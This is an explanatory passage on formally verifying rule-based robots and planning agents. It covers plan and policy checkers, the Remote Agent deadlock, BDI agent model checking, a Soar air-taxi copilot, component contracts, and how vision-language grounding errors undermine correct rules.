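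Suppose the robot's sensors support both the belief that an object is rolling and the belief that there is no real object. Under its rules, doing nothing leads to a broken glass and is therefore a wrong action. Reaching out means that it is handling a light effect and that its sensing was wrong. Neither choice is consistent with the requirements, so the robot should consult more sensors before it acts. It can decide once a reading rules out one of the two beliefs.

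This check can expose a wrong belief only if the belief contradicts something else. Suppose the robot mistakes a rolling glass for a light effect. Doing nothing is then consistent with all its rules, so the check finds no error, and the glass breaks.

The same method can find reasoning that never reaches a stable conclusion. Qu and Veres add two rules that sound sensible: the robot should stop the object if it is going to end up useless, and should not stop it if it isn't. Suppose a real glass is rolling and the robot plans to stop it. The glass will not fall, so it will not break or become useless, and the robot should not stop it. But then the glass will fall, break and become useless, so the robot should stop it. This happens because the new rules use a prediction that already takes the robot's help into account, when they should use a prediction of what would happen without it.

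A robot that reasons this way has to do it quickly. The largest model that Qu and Veres tested had 352 statements and about 2.7 × 10^98 reachable states. Checking its consistency took less than a thousandth of a second, and checking its stability took 0.022 seconds, compared with 73 seconds for a standard model-checking formula. The checks are fast because the program stores sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing them. However, the test rules formed regular rings in which each statement made the next one true, and a less regular set of household rules may not compress as well.

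### Checking one plan, step by step

A program can also check a finished plan against its planning domain. The best-known one is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe in *VAL*. It takes a planning domain, a starting state, a goal and a plan. For each action in turn, it checks that the preconditions hold in the current state, then removes the statements the action makes false and adds those it makes true. The plan is valid if every action passes and the goal holds at the end.

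In the mug example, if the robot starts in the hall, a plan that consists only of the `pick-up` action fails at once because the precondition `(robot-at counter)` is false. VAL can report this and advise making the precondition true, but it does not work out which action would do so. If the plan first moves the robot to the counter, every precondition holds and the plan is valid.

Some conditions, such as a battery staying above a minimum charge, must hold throughout an action, so checking only the beginning and end is not enough. Howey and colleagues give the example t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but the condition fails at t = 1, where the expression is −1. VAL therefore has to find the points where such an expression crosses zero. Its developers used it in planning operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charge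 followed a complicated curve.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, since the checker follows a single path. The plan-checking program VAL checked several thousand plans in an international planning competition, but it can contain mistakes itself. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warn that VAL's speed optimisations make it harder to tell whether the program follows the intended meaning of PDDL, the language used to describe planning problems.

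A plan is valid only for its starting state. If someone moves the mug to the table, the robot needs a new plan and a new check. A policy that covers many starting states needs a different kind of check.

### Checking a policy in every state it can reach

In *Prompt, Prove, Patch*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) combine a language model that writes rules with a program that tries to prove them correct. They want one policy for each planning domain that solves every task in it, regardless of how many objects there are or where they start.

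The rules can refer only to features, not to particular objects such as package 3. A feature is a number or yes-or-no fact that a program can compute from any state and goal, such as the number of packages not yet delivered. One part of each rule tests the features of the current state, and the other specifies how an action must change them. The rule permits any action with the required result, and sometimes there are several.

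Because the policy can leave a choice open, one successful run does not establish that it always works. The checker starts from the initial state, finds every action that the rules permit, adds the resulting states and continues until it finds no new ones. The policy passes if every path through these states comes to an end at the goal. It can fail in two ways:

- An open state is a state short of the goal in which the rules permit no action.
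- A cycle is a series of permitted actions that leads back to an earlier state, so the agent could go round forever.

On a finite set of states, a path that fails to reach the goal either ends in an open state or continues forever, in which case it must revisit a state. A disastrous action also shows up as one of these two failures. If a robot smashes the only mug, the checker does not flag the smash but later reports that the robot is stuck or repeating states, and someone then has to trace the problem back to its cause.

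The language model, ChatGPT 5.5, starts with no rules. It revises the policy each time the checker returns a counterexample, until the checker finds no more. Another program can suggest features that distinguish the problem states, such as an open state from a nearby goal state, but the model almost always wrote its own, more complex features instead. Once a policy passes the checker, the model runs it on a separate set of larger tasks and revises it if it fails.

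This arrangement avoids a weakness of the kitchen study, in which GPT-4 supplied the rules, the facts and the criticism. Here the language model's proposals may be wrong, but a search evaluates them independently of the model.

### Four rules for delivering packages

In the Delivery domain, a truck moves around a grid and takes packages to their targets. The policy that the language model wrote uses six features:

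- r: the number of packages not at their targets
- c: the number of packages in the truck
- ru: the number of packages in the truck whose target is the truck's current cell
- pt: the number of undelivered packages waiting in the truck's current cell
- dp: the distance from the truck to the nearest undelivered package
- dg: the distance from the truck to the target of a package it is carrying

It has four rules:

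| Rule | Applies when | The action must |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deliver | ru > 0 | lower r, c and ru |
| 2. Go to target | c > 0 and ru = 0 | lower dg and leave r unchanged |
| 3. Pick up | c = 0 and pt > 0 | raise c and leave r unchanged |
| 4. Go to package | c = 0, pt = 0 and r > 0 | lower dp and leave c and r unchanged |

The smallest interesting case has three cells in a line. The truck starts in cell 1, the package starts in cell 3, and the package's target is cell 2. The truck can move to a neighbouring cell, pick up a package in its own cell, or put one down there. A dash means there is nothing to measure.

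| Truck | Package | r | c | ru | pt | dp | dg | Rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | Cell 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | 4 | Move to cell 2 |
| Cell 2 | Cell 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 4 | Move to cell 3 |
| Cell 3 | Cell 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 3 | Pick up |
| Cell 3 | In truck | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 2 | Move to cell 2 |
| Cell 2 | In truck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | Put down |
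| Cell 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | None | Goal reached |

To prove the policy correct for this task, the checker also has to consider the actions that the truck did not take. In the second row, the truck could go back to cell 1, but that would raise dp from 1 to 2, and rule 4 requires dp to fall. In the fourth row, the truck could put the package back down in cell 3, but rule 2 forbids this because the checker treats the distance dg as infinite when the truck carries nothing. The rules allow exactly one action in every row but the last, no state repeats, and the path ends at the goal.

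The truck also stops when it should. Once the package is in cell 2, r and pt are both 0, so no rule applies. By contrast, the kitchen rule that took the mug back out of the cabinet still applied after the mug had been put away.

If rule 3 is deleted, the truck still drives to cell 3, where the package is waiting. Rules 1 and 2 do not apply, because the truck is carrying nothing. Rule 4 does not apply either, because it requires that no undelivered package be waiting in the truck's cell. The package is not at its target and the rules permit no action, so this is an open state. This state, an empty truck beside a waiting package, is the counterexample, and it shows which rule is missing.

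If rule 3 is restored but rule 4 no longer requires dp to fall, rule 4 permits any action that leaves c and r unchanged. The truck can only go from cell 1 to cell 2, but from there it can go on to cell 3 or back to cell 1. The checker reports the cycle between cells 1 and 2.

Testing could easily miss this fault. If the truck chose between the two directions at random, with equal odds, each time it reached cell 2, the chance of its turning back ten times in a row would be less than one in a thousand. It would nearly always deliver the package before anyone noticed a problem. But if it always chose the left-hand cell, it would never deliver anything. The checker rejects the policy in either case because a policy must work for every choice that the rules leave open. This is stricter than some users need, but it means the guarantee holds however the truck breaks ties.

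### Results in fifteen planning domains

Drexler and colleagues tried the method on 15 standard domains, most of them from planning competitions. They generated 100 training tasks for each domain except one, which had five, and kept the largest tasks for the final test. The table shows six of the domains.

| Domain | Revisions | Rules | Training tasks proved | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
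| Delivery | 1 | 4 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Logistics | 9 | 14 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Hiking | 28 | 31 | 95 of 95 | 100 of 100 |
| Barman | 69 | 18 | 98 of 98 | 100 of 100 |
| Floortile | 329 | 11 | 97 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Driverlog | 8 | 22 | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Across all 15 domains, the policies solved 1,370 of 1,410 test tasks. Two leading general-purpose planners, which search for a new plan for every task, solved 1,207 and 1,170 with half an hour per task. In Floortile, the policy solved every test task and the planners solved none. The planners were faster on the tasks that all three could solve, so the policies' advantage is on the harder tasks.

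Drexler and colleagues suggest that the model may have needed so little help in Delivery because other researchers had already published policies for that domain in the same kind of language. They know of no such published policies for Barman, Driverlog, Floortile, Hiking or Logistics.

In Floortile and Driverlog, the proof results on the training tasks did not match the test results. The checker could not prove the Floortile policy on three of the training tasks, yet the policy solved every test task. This is possible because a test run follows only one of the paths that the rules permit, while a proof has to cover them all. The Driverlog policy passed the proof on all 100 training tasks and solved all 100 tasks in the intermediate set, but it failed on 40 of the 100 larger test tasks. These were the only failures in the generated tests.

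The cause is a missing feature. In Driverlog, trucks deliver packages, but some drivers must also finish at particular places. The available features can measure the distance from a group of drivers to a group of targets, but not from each driver to that driver's own target. Suppose Ann should be at the depot and Bob at the station, and Ann is standing at the station. The distance from the misplaced drivers to the unfilled targets is zero because Ann is at Bob's target. That distance cannot fall any further, so it cannot guide Ann away. Drexler and colleagues propose adding a feature that sums each driver's distance to the right target.

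Rewriting the rules with the existing features could not have solved this problem in general, because those features cannot express the distinction the rules need. The intermediate tasks were also poorly suited to revealing the problem, which cannot occur with a single driver because there is no other driver whose place it could take. These tasks had larger maps than the training tasks but only one or two drivers, while the test tasks had two to four.

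### What the proof covers, and why it stops at small tasks

The proofs cover only the training tasks. For larger tasks, the evidence is that the policy worked when someone ran it. As Driverlog shows, even a hundred proofs about small tasks do not prove that the policy works on larger ones.

Even on the training tasks, a proof takes the planning domain, the starting state and the goal as given, so the Delivery proof would still succeed if the real truck sometimes dropped packages. To prove something about a realistic robot, engineers have to include such failures in the model, which makes it larger.

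Size is the main obstacle to proving more. On the line of three cells, the truck can be in three places and the package in four, counting the truck itself, which gives 12 states. Each further package multiplies the number by four if the truck can carry any number of them, so ten packages give more than three million. In general, with k cells and p packages, the number of states is:

k × (k + 1)^p

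A five-by-five grid with four packages has about 11 million states. The largest Delivery tests had 12 packages and a grid size of 13. For a 13-by-13 grid, the formula gives about 10^29 states. Facts unrelated to the packages, such as which doors are open, multiply the number further.

The checker does not have to examine all of these states, because it follows only the actions the policy permits. On the line of three cells, it visits 6 of the 12 states. A policy that leaves few choices open is therefore easier to check as well as easier to predict. But when two packages are equally near, the Delivery policy lets the truck fetch either, so the checker has to follow both choices and everything that comes after them.

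Because the checker could not handle large tasks, Drexler and colleagues had to shrink the training tasks in two domains, Hiking and Childsnack, and told the language model not to attempt proofs on the intermediate tasks. They would prefer a single proof that covers a whole family of tasks, whatever the number of packages, but leave that for future work.

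## What has been proved about rule-based robots and spacecraft?

Engineers have also run model checkers on software for real spacecraft, aircraft and robots. An early example was the Remote Agent, a NASA program that took control of the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. This was the first operational use of artificial intelligence in space flight.

### The Remote Agent

The Remote Agent had a planner that scheduled tasks, an executive that carried them out, and a diagnosis program that looked for faults in the spacecraft. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues searched the executive for errors in 1997 and again after the flight.

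The executive ran several tasks at once, and these could conflict if, for example, one needed a camera on while another needed it off. Each task therefore locked the conditions it depended on. A background program, the daemon, compared the table of locks with a database of what was true on board. If a locked condition stopped holding, the daemon was supposed to interrupt the tasks that relied on it.

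In 1997 the team checked two properties:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it eventually stops.

The model checker, SPIN, could not read the executive's programming language, so the team rewrote the relevant part by hand, reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the verification about one week. A typical search covered 3,000 to 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds.

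They found five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors. In one of them, the daemon could sleep through a fault:

1. The daemon checks the locks and finds everything in order.
2. It checks whether anything has changed while it was working. Nothing has, so it decides to sleep.
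3. A locked condition fails, and a signal goes out to wake the daemon.
4. The daemon, which is still awake, goes to sleep.

The signal arrives after the daemon has checked whether to sleep but before the sleep starts, so the daemon goes to sleep anyway. Havelund and colleagues suggested combining the check and the start of the sleep into one uninterruptible step.

The Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. The next morning, with 70% of its objectives complete, it failed to carry out a command. Two processes in the executive had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was a gap between a check and a wait, the same mistake as in the daemon, but in code outside the 1997 model. The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of testing because it required very unlikely timing. The flight team found the cause that day, and a six-hour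 run later in the week completed the remaining objectives.

The episode is good evidence for model checking, because the kind of error that the checker had found and testing had missed stopped a spacecraft's software. It also shows the risk of checking only part of a system. The 1997 search covered every order of events in the model, but it didn't cover neighbouring code with the same flaw. A counterexample can reveal a type of mistake that is worth looking for in the rest of the system.

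Modelling the rest of the executive by hand would have taken a lot of work, so Havelund and colleagues developed Java PathFinder, which automatically translated Java programs for SPIN. After the flight, they used it to find the deadlock without help from the team that had debugged the spacecraft. They still had to pick out the suspicious code by eye and rewrite it in Java.

### Agents with beliefs and goals

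A later version of Java PathFinder runs the program itself and explores all its possible executions. Dennis and colleagues use an extension of it, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), to check belief-desire-intention agents. These agents have beliefs, desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals they are currently pursuing).

The programmer writes plans that tell the agent how to respond to new goals and beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, give an example, shown here in slightly different words:

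```
WHEN the goal is to eat
IF   the agent believes it has money
AND  the agent believes it has no food
THEN adopt the goal of going to the shop
     buy food
     adopt the goal of going home
     eat
     record the belief that it has eaten
```

A plan resembles a production rule, but it can contain a series of actions and further goals, and the agent can reconsider its plans and goals along the way. The last line records a belief because the agent has reached the end of the plan, but nothing in the plan checks that the agent has eaten.

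Dennis and colleagues write their agents in Gwendolen, a language for such plans. They replace the agent's sensors and motors with a small program that supplies a new random combination of perceptions each time the agent acts. To try every combination, AJPF saves the agent's state at each choice, follows one option, then returns and tries the others.

This removes the need for a hand-written model of the agent, which was the laborious part of the Remote Agent study. But it assumes that the agent's reasoning takes no time, so beliefs arrive only when the agent acts. The daemon's error depended on information arriving between a decision and the next step, so this kind of check could miss a similar error.

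One of their examples is a robot that searches a collapsed building for a buried person. The building is a grid of nine squares, and the robot can detect the person only from the same square. AJPF proved this property of the searching robot, s:

□(**B**ₛ can_leave → (**B**ₛ found ∨ **B**ₛ area_empty))

AJPF proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square.

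Neither result guarantees that the robot finds anyone. To prove that it does, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is in that square, and the person does not move. A theorem prover then derives that the robot eventually finds the person. The derivation fails without the third assumption, because the person could always be in a different square from the robot.

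The published program shows how much depends on the other two assumptions. The robot records its current square as empty if it has no belief that a person is there, so a single missed detection creates a false belief. It also records that it is in the next square before it sends the command to move. If its wheels were stuck, it could mark all nine squares as empty without moving and conclude that it could leave, and both properties that AJPF proved would still hold.

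### Satellites and cars

Dennis and colleagues also checked agents from earlier work on small satellites flying in formation. Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines. If a line breaks, the agent can switch to the other one. The developers had tested the agents in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that caused hardware failures, and on a physical test rig, where people could push the satellites off course.

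Model checking still found situations that the agents did not handle. In one, a satellite received a report of another broken thruster after it had abandoned a manoeuvre. In another, a thruster broke again after a successful repair. The team added plans for these cases. The table shows some of the properties that AJPF then proved.

| Property | Assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | Planning and movement succeed; no thruster breaks | 33 | 10 s |
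| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | Planning and movement succeed; only thruster x can break, and the agent can always repair it | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | Planning succeeds; any thruster can break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The lead agent eventually believes the satellites have formed a line | All four satellites report that they are in position | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |

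The second property covers only one thruster because the search became too large when the other two could also break. AJPF is slow even for modest searches because it has to run the agent's program to reach each new state. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite a property that took nine hours to check in AJPF and 65 seconds in SPIN.

Yang and Holvoet instead generate a model automatically from an agent written in their own language, vGOAL, and pass it to faster model checkers. They prove that the model and the agent behave equivalently, which addresses the main objection to checking a model. They tried the method on a real logistics system with three mobile robots. Their models can also include the probability that each action succeeds, whereas the satellite proofs had to assume that planning always works.

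A proof about an agent can also build on a proof about physics. Loos and colleagues had proved that a car will not hit the car in front if its controller obeys certain rules about a safe distance. The distance depends on the cars' speeds, their brakes and the reaction time. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent that follows these rules while also trying to drive at the speed limit, and AJPF proved:

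□(**A** accelerate → **B** safe)

Here **A** means that the car's last action was the one named. Whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance behind the car in front. The check even covered the case in which the driver seems to brake and accelerate at once, which a faulty sensor might report.

This property is weaker than the rules in the earlier proof, which also require a moving car to brake when the distance is unsafe. A car that drove at a steady speed into the car in front would satisfy it, because it would not be accelerating. The agent has a plan for braking, but verifying this property doesn't check that plan. This is a validation problem, which a faster model checker would not reveal.

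### A copilot made of production rules

Soar agents need a different tool because they consist of production rules rather than Gwendolen plans. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that translates Soar rules for the model checker nuXmv. The team used it on a copilot for an air taxi, which they also tested in a flight simulator with a human pilot in command.

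One of the copilot's rules is, in plain words:

```
IF   the current task is takeoff
AND  the flight mode is vertical
AND  the throttle is below 0.9
THEN propose the takeoff operator
```

The translator turns a rule's conditions into a test on the model's current state and the rule's result into a change to the model's next state. nuXmv then follows Soar's cycle of choosing an operator and applying it.

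The copilot compares position readings from GPS, a laser scanner and a motion sensor. If the sensor in use seems unreliable, the copilot alerts the pilot, who decides whether to stop using it. nuXmv verified that the copilot does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. The team ran 50 queries across this scenario and an aborted landing. Other queries checked whether the throttle stays within its maximum of 1.0, and whether an excessive GPS error always leads the copilot to mark a sensor as unreliable.

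Verification and simulation together exposed nine errors, five in the copilot's design, two in the requirements, and two in the translator. In one design error, the rules covered throttle values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle could exceed its maximum. A table of conditions can reveal this kind of gap without any model of the aircraft.

The copilot could also recommend a new sensor without checking that it was reliable. This design error does not violate the property about waiting for a fault and for the pilot's agreement. The team found it by comparing the copilot with an earlier design model, whose requirements included the check.

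The translator errors are more worrying because they can make a proof worthless. The translator had declared some decimal numbers as whole numbers, and nuXmv then "proved" properties that should have failed. The team became suspicious because the proofs finished immediately. Including some properties known to be false would help users of such a translator catch these errors.

nuXmv also needs to know how the aircraft responds to the copilot, so the team added relationships that they had taken from the simulator, such as the effect of the throttle on altitude. Without them, nuXmv returned counterexamples. In one, the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle. In another, the sensors went wrong but recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the problem. The first looks like a result of leaving out the physics, but the second could plausibly happen as an aircraft flies between tall buildings.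 An assumption that removes a false alarm may remove a real hazard along with it.

Even with a good model of the aircraft, the copilot could misjudge which sensors are reliable. It treats a sensor as reliable if at least one other sensor gives a similar reading. This catches a single bad reading, but two sensors with the same error would both pass. The proofs about the pilot and copilot as a team also assume that the pilot responds to every alert. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave late or missing responses for future work.

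Agents that learn or choose at random are harder to translate. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) report that a 2025 framework handles Soar agents with reinforcement learning. Their own study covers three small agents, each written in both Soar and ACT-R. One eats when hungry, drinks when thirsty, and eats first if it is both. They translated the agents for nuXmv by hand but did not run the verification. They also left out several features that are hard to represent, including ACT-R's changing utilities and Soar's ability to learn new rules. The kitchen robot in Zhu and Simmons's study chose among its rules at random according to their utilities, so a similar translation would omit part of how it decides.

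### Contracts between components

A robot's decision-maker is only one of its components, and no single verification method suits them all. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) give each component a contract that states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold.

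Suppose a rover inspects drums of nuclear waste. Its navigation component might guarantee that the rover stays at least half a metre from every drum on its map, assuming that the position it receives is accurate to within ten centimetres. The component that estimates the position must then guarantee that accuracy. If it can guarantee only twenty centimetres, the contracts are incompatible, and the engineers can discover this before either component is finished.

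Luckcuck and colleagues provide rules of logic for deriving properties of the whole robot from its components' contracts, and they apply the method to a rover that inspects a nuclear site. Engineers first reduce the robot's software by hand to a simpler model of its most important components. They then choose how to check each component against its contract, such as model checking for one, mathematical proof for another and testing for a neural network.

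This freedom can also help when the state space grows. In earlier work on an inspection rover, some of the same researchers found that one tool could not verify the route planner on grids larger than four by four. They then turned to Event-B, which uses proof instead of search, and verified a simplified version of the planner for grids of any size.

The logic for combining contracts is exact, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the evidence for each contract. If a neural network estimates the robot's position, the evidence for its accuracy may be a few hundred test runs, and the property proved for the whole robot then depends on those runs too. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore also use the contracts to generate monitors, which check the messages between components for violations while the robot operates. These monitors cannot detect a wrong position that looks normal unless another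 message contradicts it.

In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose that a belief-desire-intention agent make the main decisions for such robots, like where to go next, and that neural networks do narrower jobs, like classifying images. AJPF could then check the agent's decisions. The part containing the agent also receives all the robot's information, so that it can explain what the robot did.

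In a proposed design that had not yet been built, an operator could ask, for example, why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B. The rover could reply that its sensors had detected an obstacle on the way to B and show the image. The operator could then see whether the obstacle was real, which a proof about the agent could not establish. An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint beside a drum. The agent would try out the instruction internally and report which safety rule prevents it.

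### Correct decisions based on false beliefs

A proof of this kind shows that an agent decides correctly given its beliefs, not that the beliefs are true. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this limit by comparing the agent to a person. People generally consider someone's behaviour safe if that person weighed the available information and competently chose what seemed the safest option, even if the result was bad.

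On this view, a successful proof rules out accidents in which the agent chooses an action it believes to be dangerous, but not those in which it chooses a dangerous action because its beliefs are false. If the proof covered the right property and the checker was sound, accident investigators can therefore concentrate on what the agent believed and why.

The comparison with people has a weakness, because judging whether someone is fit to drive involves testing their eyesight as well as their decisions. A driver also usually notices when the windscreen has fogged up, whereas the searching robot treats a square where its sensor failed in the same way as a square where nobody is buried.

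An agent may, however, notice a problem when its actions stop working. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes agents that keep a description of each action's preconditions and expected effects, much like a planning domain. While an action is in progress, the agent compares what it observes with what it expected, and marks the action as failed if they differ.

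One example is a Mars rover that must drive from A to B to collect a rock. If the drive takes too much time or energy, the agent records a failure. It tries again if the failure seems to be a one-off. If the failures persist, it stops relying on the description of that action, and a planner looks for a replacement, such as another route. If none is good enough, the agent learns a new description from experience. AJPF can then check the revised plans before the rover uses them.

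This would address an error that the other proofs don't cover, where the written effects of an action were once true but no longer are. Stringer and colleagues had not yet implemented the proposal. Checking the new plans could be slow, since AJPF needed more than an hour to check one property of a satellite, so they hope to identify changes that don't require a new check, such as replacing an action with another that has the same effects. They also warn that learning from failure is unsuitable where failure is dangerous, as with a drone, and that a controlled stop would be safer.

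Finding the cause of a failure is harder. Stringer and colleagues allow for errors in the descriptions of actions, but they assume that all reports to the agent are correct. Without that assumption, a mismatch between the expected and reported results could come from a wrong description of the action or from a wrong belief about what happened. If the rover reaches B but its position sensor reports that it is still at A, the agent may replace a correct description of driving with a false one.

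## What if the agent's symbols do not match the world?

A proof that an agent decides correctly given its beliefs is of little use if many of those beliefs are false. The agent forms its beliefs from sensor data, a step called grounding. If grounding goes wrong, a correct rule can produce a wrong action.

Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, wrote a planning domain for a simulated household robot. One of its rules, in plain words, is:

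```
ACTION      drive to <object>
ALLOWED IF  <object> is out of reach
AND         <object> is not inside a closed container
```

The rule is correct, because a robot cannot reach a bowl in a closed cabinet until it opens the cabinet. But if the robot mistakes the closed door for an open one, the rule allows it to drive to the bowl, and it ends up facing a closed door.

A missing fact can cause the same problem, because planners usually make the closed-world assumption that unrecorded statements are false. This works for a train timetable, where an unlisted train doesn't run, but works badly in a kitchen that the robot has only partly seen. If nobody has recorded that the bowl is in the cabinet, the planner assumes that it isn't, and the rule lets the robot drive to it. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren,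 2026) describes a robot with this problem. When asked to bring a hidden bowl to the sink, it keeps planning to drive to the bowl and never finishes.

An agent can instead mark such statements as unknown, as the kitchen robot in Zhu and Simmons's study did with general facts. Someone then has to decide what the agent should do when a rule depends on a statement marked unknown.

Even when the agent has grounded every statement in a rule correctly, the rule itself can be wrong because it leaves out a condition. The household domain allows the robot to grasp any movable object within reach if the gripper is empty, even if the object is too heavy, stuck to the shelf or under a pile of plates. An engineer could add those conditions, but the object might also be hot, or a child might be holding it. No list of preconditions is ever complete, which is known as the qualification problem.

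### Asking a model what is true, or what to do

The ViPlan benchmark compares two ways of using a vision-language model. In one, the model looks at an image and chooses the actions itself. In the other, the model only does the grounding, and a conventional planner chooses the actions. The figures below come from the 2026 version of the paper.

When the model does the grounding, it first answers a yes-or-no question about each statement that could describe the scene, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The planner uses the answers to make a plan. The model then answers questions about each action's preconditions before the action and about its effects afterwards. If an answer differs from what the planning domain predicts, the model reassesses the whole scene and the planner makes a new plan.

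When the model chooses the actions, it receives the image, the goal, a description of the available actions and a record of what it has already tried. It outputs a plan or a single action. The robot carries out only one action before it queries the model again, so this method can also recover from mistakes.

Merler and colleagues tested both methods on 75 tasks in each of two settings. The first is Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about stacking blocks, with images that show three to six coloured blocks in columns. The second is a set of household tasks, such as sorting books and cleaning out drawers, which take 4 to 15 actions in a simulator called iGibson. The team screened 21 open models, then ran four versions of each method on the best five. The table shows the average share of tasks solved.

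| Tasks | Model chooses the actions | Model grounds a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, simple | 22% | 67% |
| Blocksworld, medium | 6% | 47% |
| Blocksworld, hard | 1% | 24% |
| **Blocksworld, all** | **9%** | **46%** |
| Household, simple | 58% | 11% |
| Household, medium | 27% | 1% |
| Household, hard | 18% | 3% |
| **Household, all** | **34%** | **5%** |

The symbolic method did very well with blocks and very badly in the household, although the planner was the same in both settings. The main difference was how accurately the models answered the questions. In Blocksworld, the stronger models were almost always right about which block was on which and which column was to the left or right of another. They had more trouble judging whether a block was the topmost in its column. In the household, even the best models were less than 90% accurate on whether something was open, within reach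 or next to something else.

GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was the newest model tested and showed the same pattern. In Blocksworld, it solved 69% of the tasks when it grounded a planner and 13% when it chose the actions itself. In the household, it solved 5% by grounding and 55% by choosing actions. Its answers in Blocksworld were 98% to 99% correct. The next table shows its accuracy on different kinds of statement in the household.

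| Statement | Simple tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is holding the object | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| One object is on top of another | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| The object is inside the container | 67% | 94% | 88% |
| One object is next to another | 52% | 64% | 73% |
| The container is open | 59% | 53% | 53% |
| The object is within reach | 49% | 42% | 63% |

On the last two statements, GPT-5.2 did little better than chance. Newer models may well do better, but some of the difficulty comes from the statements themselves. Merler and colleagues point out that "next to" and "within reach" need interpretation, while "holding" is fairly clear.

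The planning domain can also cause a mismatch. Under its rules, driving to one object puts every other object out of reach, except the contents of an open container. If the robot drives to a mug with a plate beside it, a model could reasonably classify both as reachable from the image. That classification would be correct, but it would contradict the expected effects of the drive and could trigger a new plan. The fault would be in the rule, or in an unusual definition of "reachable".

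### What the models knew without looking

In the household tests, Merler and colleagues gave both methods privileged information from the simulator about things outside the camera's view, because the robot would otherwise have had to explore a lot. The model that chose actions received this information as text, and the planner received it as ready-made statements. The symbolic method failed on 95% of the household tasks even though its model had to judge only what the camera showed.

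To find out how much the images mattered, a test on one model, InternVL3.5 38B, replaced them with blank ones and left the text unchanged. The grounding method had solved 83% of the Blocksworld tasks with the original images, but without them it solved no tasks in either setting. When the model chose the actions, its success rate fell from 16% to 4% in Blocksworld but stayed at 24% in the household setting.

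So the model's success in the household is not good evidence that it understood what it saw. It could do just as well, on average, by combining the text with general knowledge about homes. But with blank images, it solved five more of the simple tasks and none of the hard ones, five fewer than with the real images. Some of this may be chance, since there were only 25 tasks at each level and each was run once.

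### How small errors add up

A household robot that needs many facts can fail even when it gets each one right most of the time. Merler and colleagues report that a single task can require up to 120 judgements. If each is correct with probability *a*, and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* are correct is:

aⁿ

| Accuracy of each judgement | All 10 correct | All 40 correct | All 120 correct |
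|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1.5% | 0.0003% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 89% |

A model that is 99% accurate on each judgement has only a 30% chance of getting through 120 judgements without an error. For a 90% chance, it would need to be about 99.91% accurate. A test that scores answers one at a time can therefore make the model look much more dependable than it would be in a robot.

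Treating errors as independent is only an approximation, because a model that fails to notice a mug will probably get several statements about it wrong. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) reports that in an earlier system, VILAIN, mistakes in detecting objects carried over into the statements about them. It also finds that mistakes about objects carry over into the goal, so one misread image can lead to both a wrong belief and a wrong goal.

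When errors cluster in the same tasks, more tasks are free of error than the formula predicts for that average accuracy. In an extreme case, a model could get every judgement wrong in one task out of a hundred and every judgement right in the others. Its accuracy and its share of error-free tasks would both be 99%.

Some errors are also harmless. The Blocksworld model has to specify which columns are to the left of others, but the rule for moving a block never uses that information. This may partly explain why the models did better than the formula suggests. On the hard Blocksworld tasks, InternVL3.5 38B answered correctly 98% of the time and solved 60% of the tasks. At that accuracy, 120 independent judgements would all be correct only 9% of the time. Many of the tasks probably also needed fewer than 120 judgements.

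Other errors are worse than the formula implies, because looking again does not remove them. Merler and colleagues used settings under which a model always gives the same answer to the same question and image. In one household task, a model classified an open window as closed. The planner selected the action of opening it, and the simulator rejected that action. An agent in this position can repeat the attempt forever. In a Blocksworld task, a model wrongly classified an orange block as not being at the top of its column, so the planner ruled out a necessary move and could not find a plan.

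Reminding the models of their earlier answers and of what had gone wrong barely changed the success rates. Asking them to reason step by step did not consistently help either.

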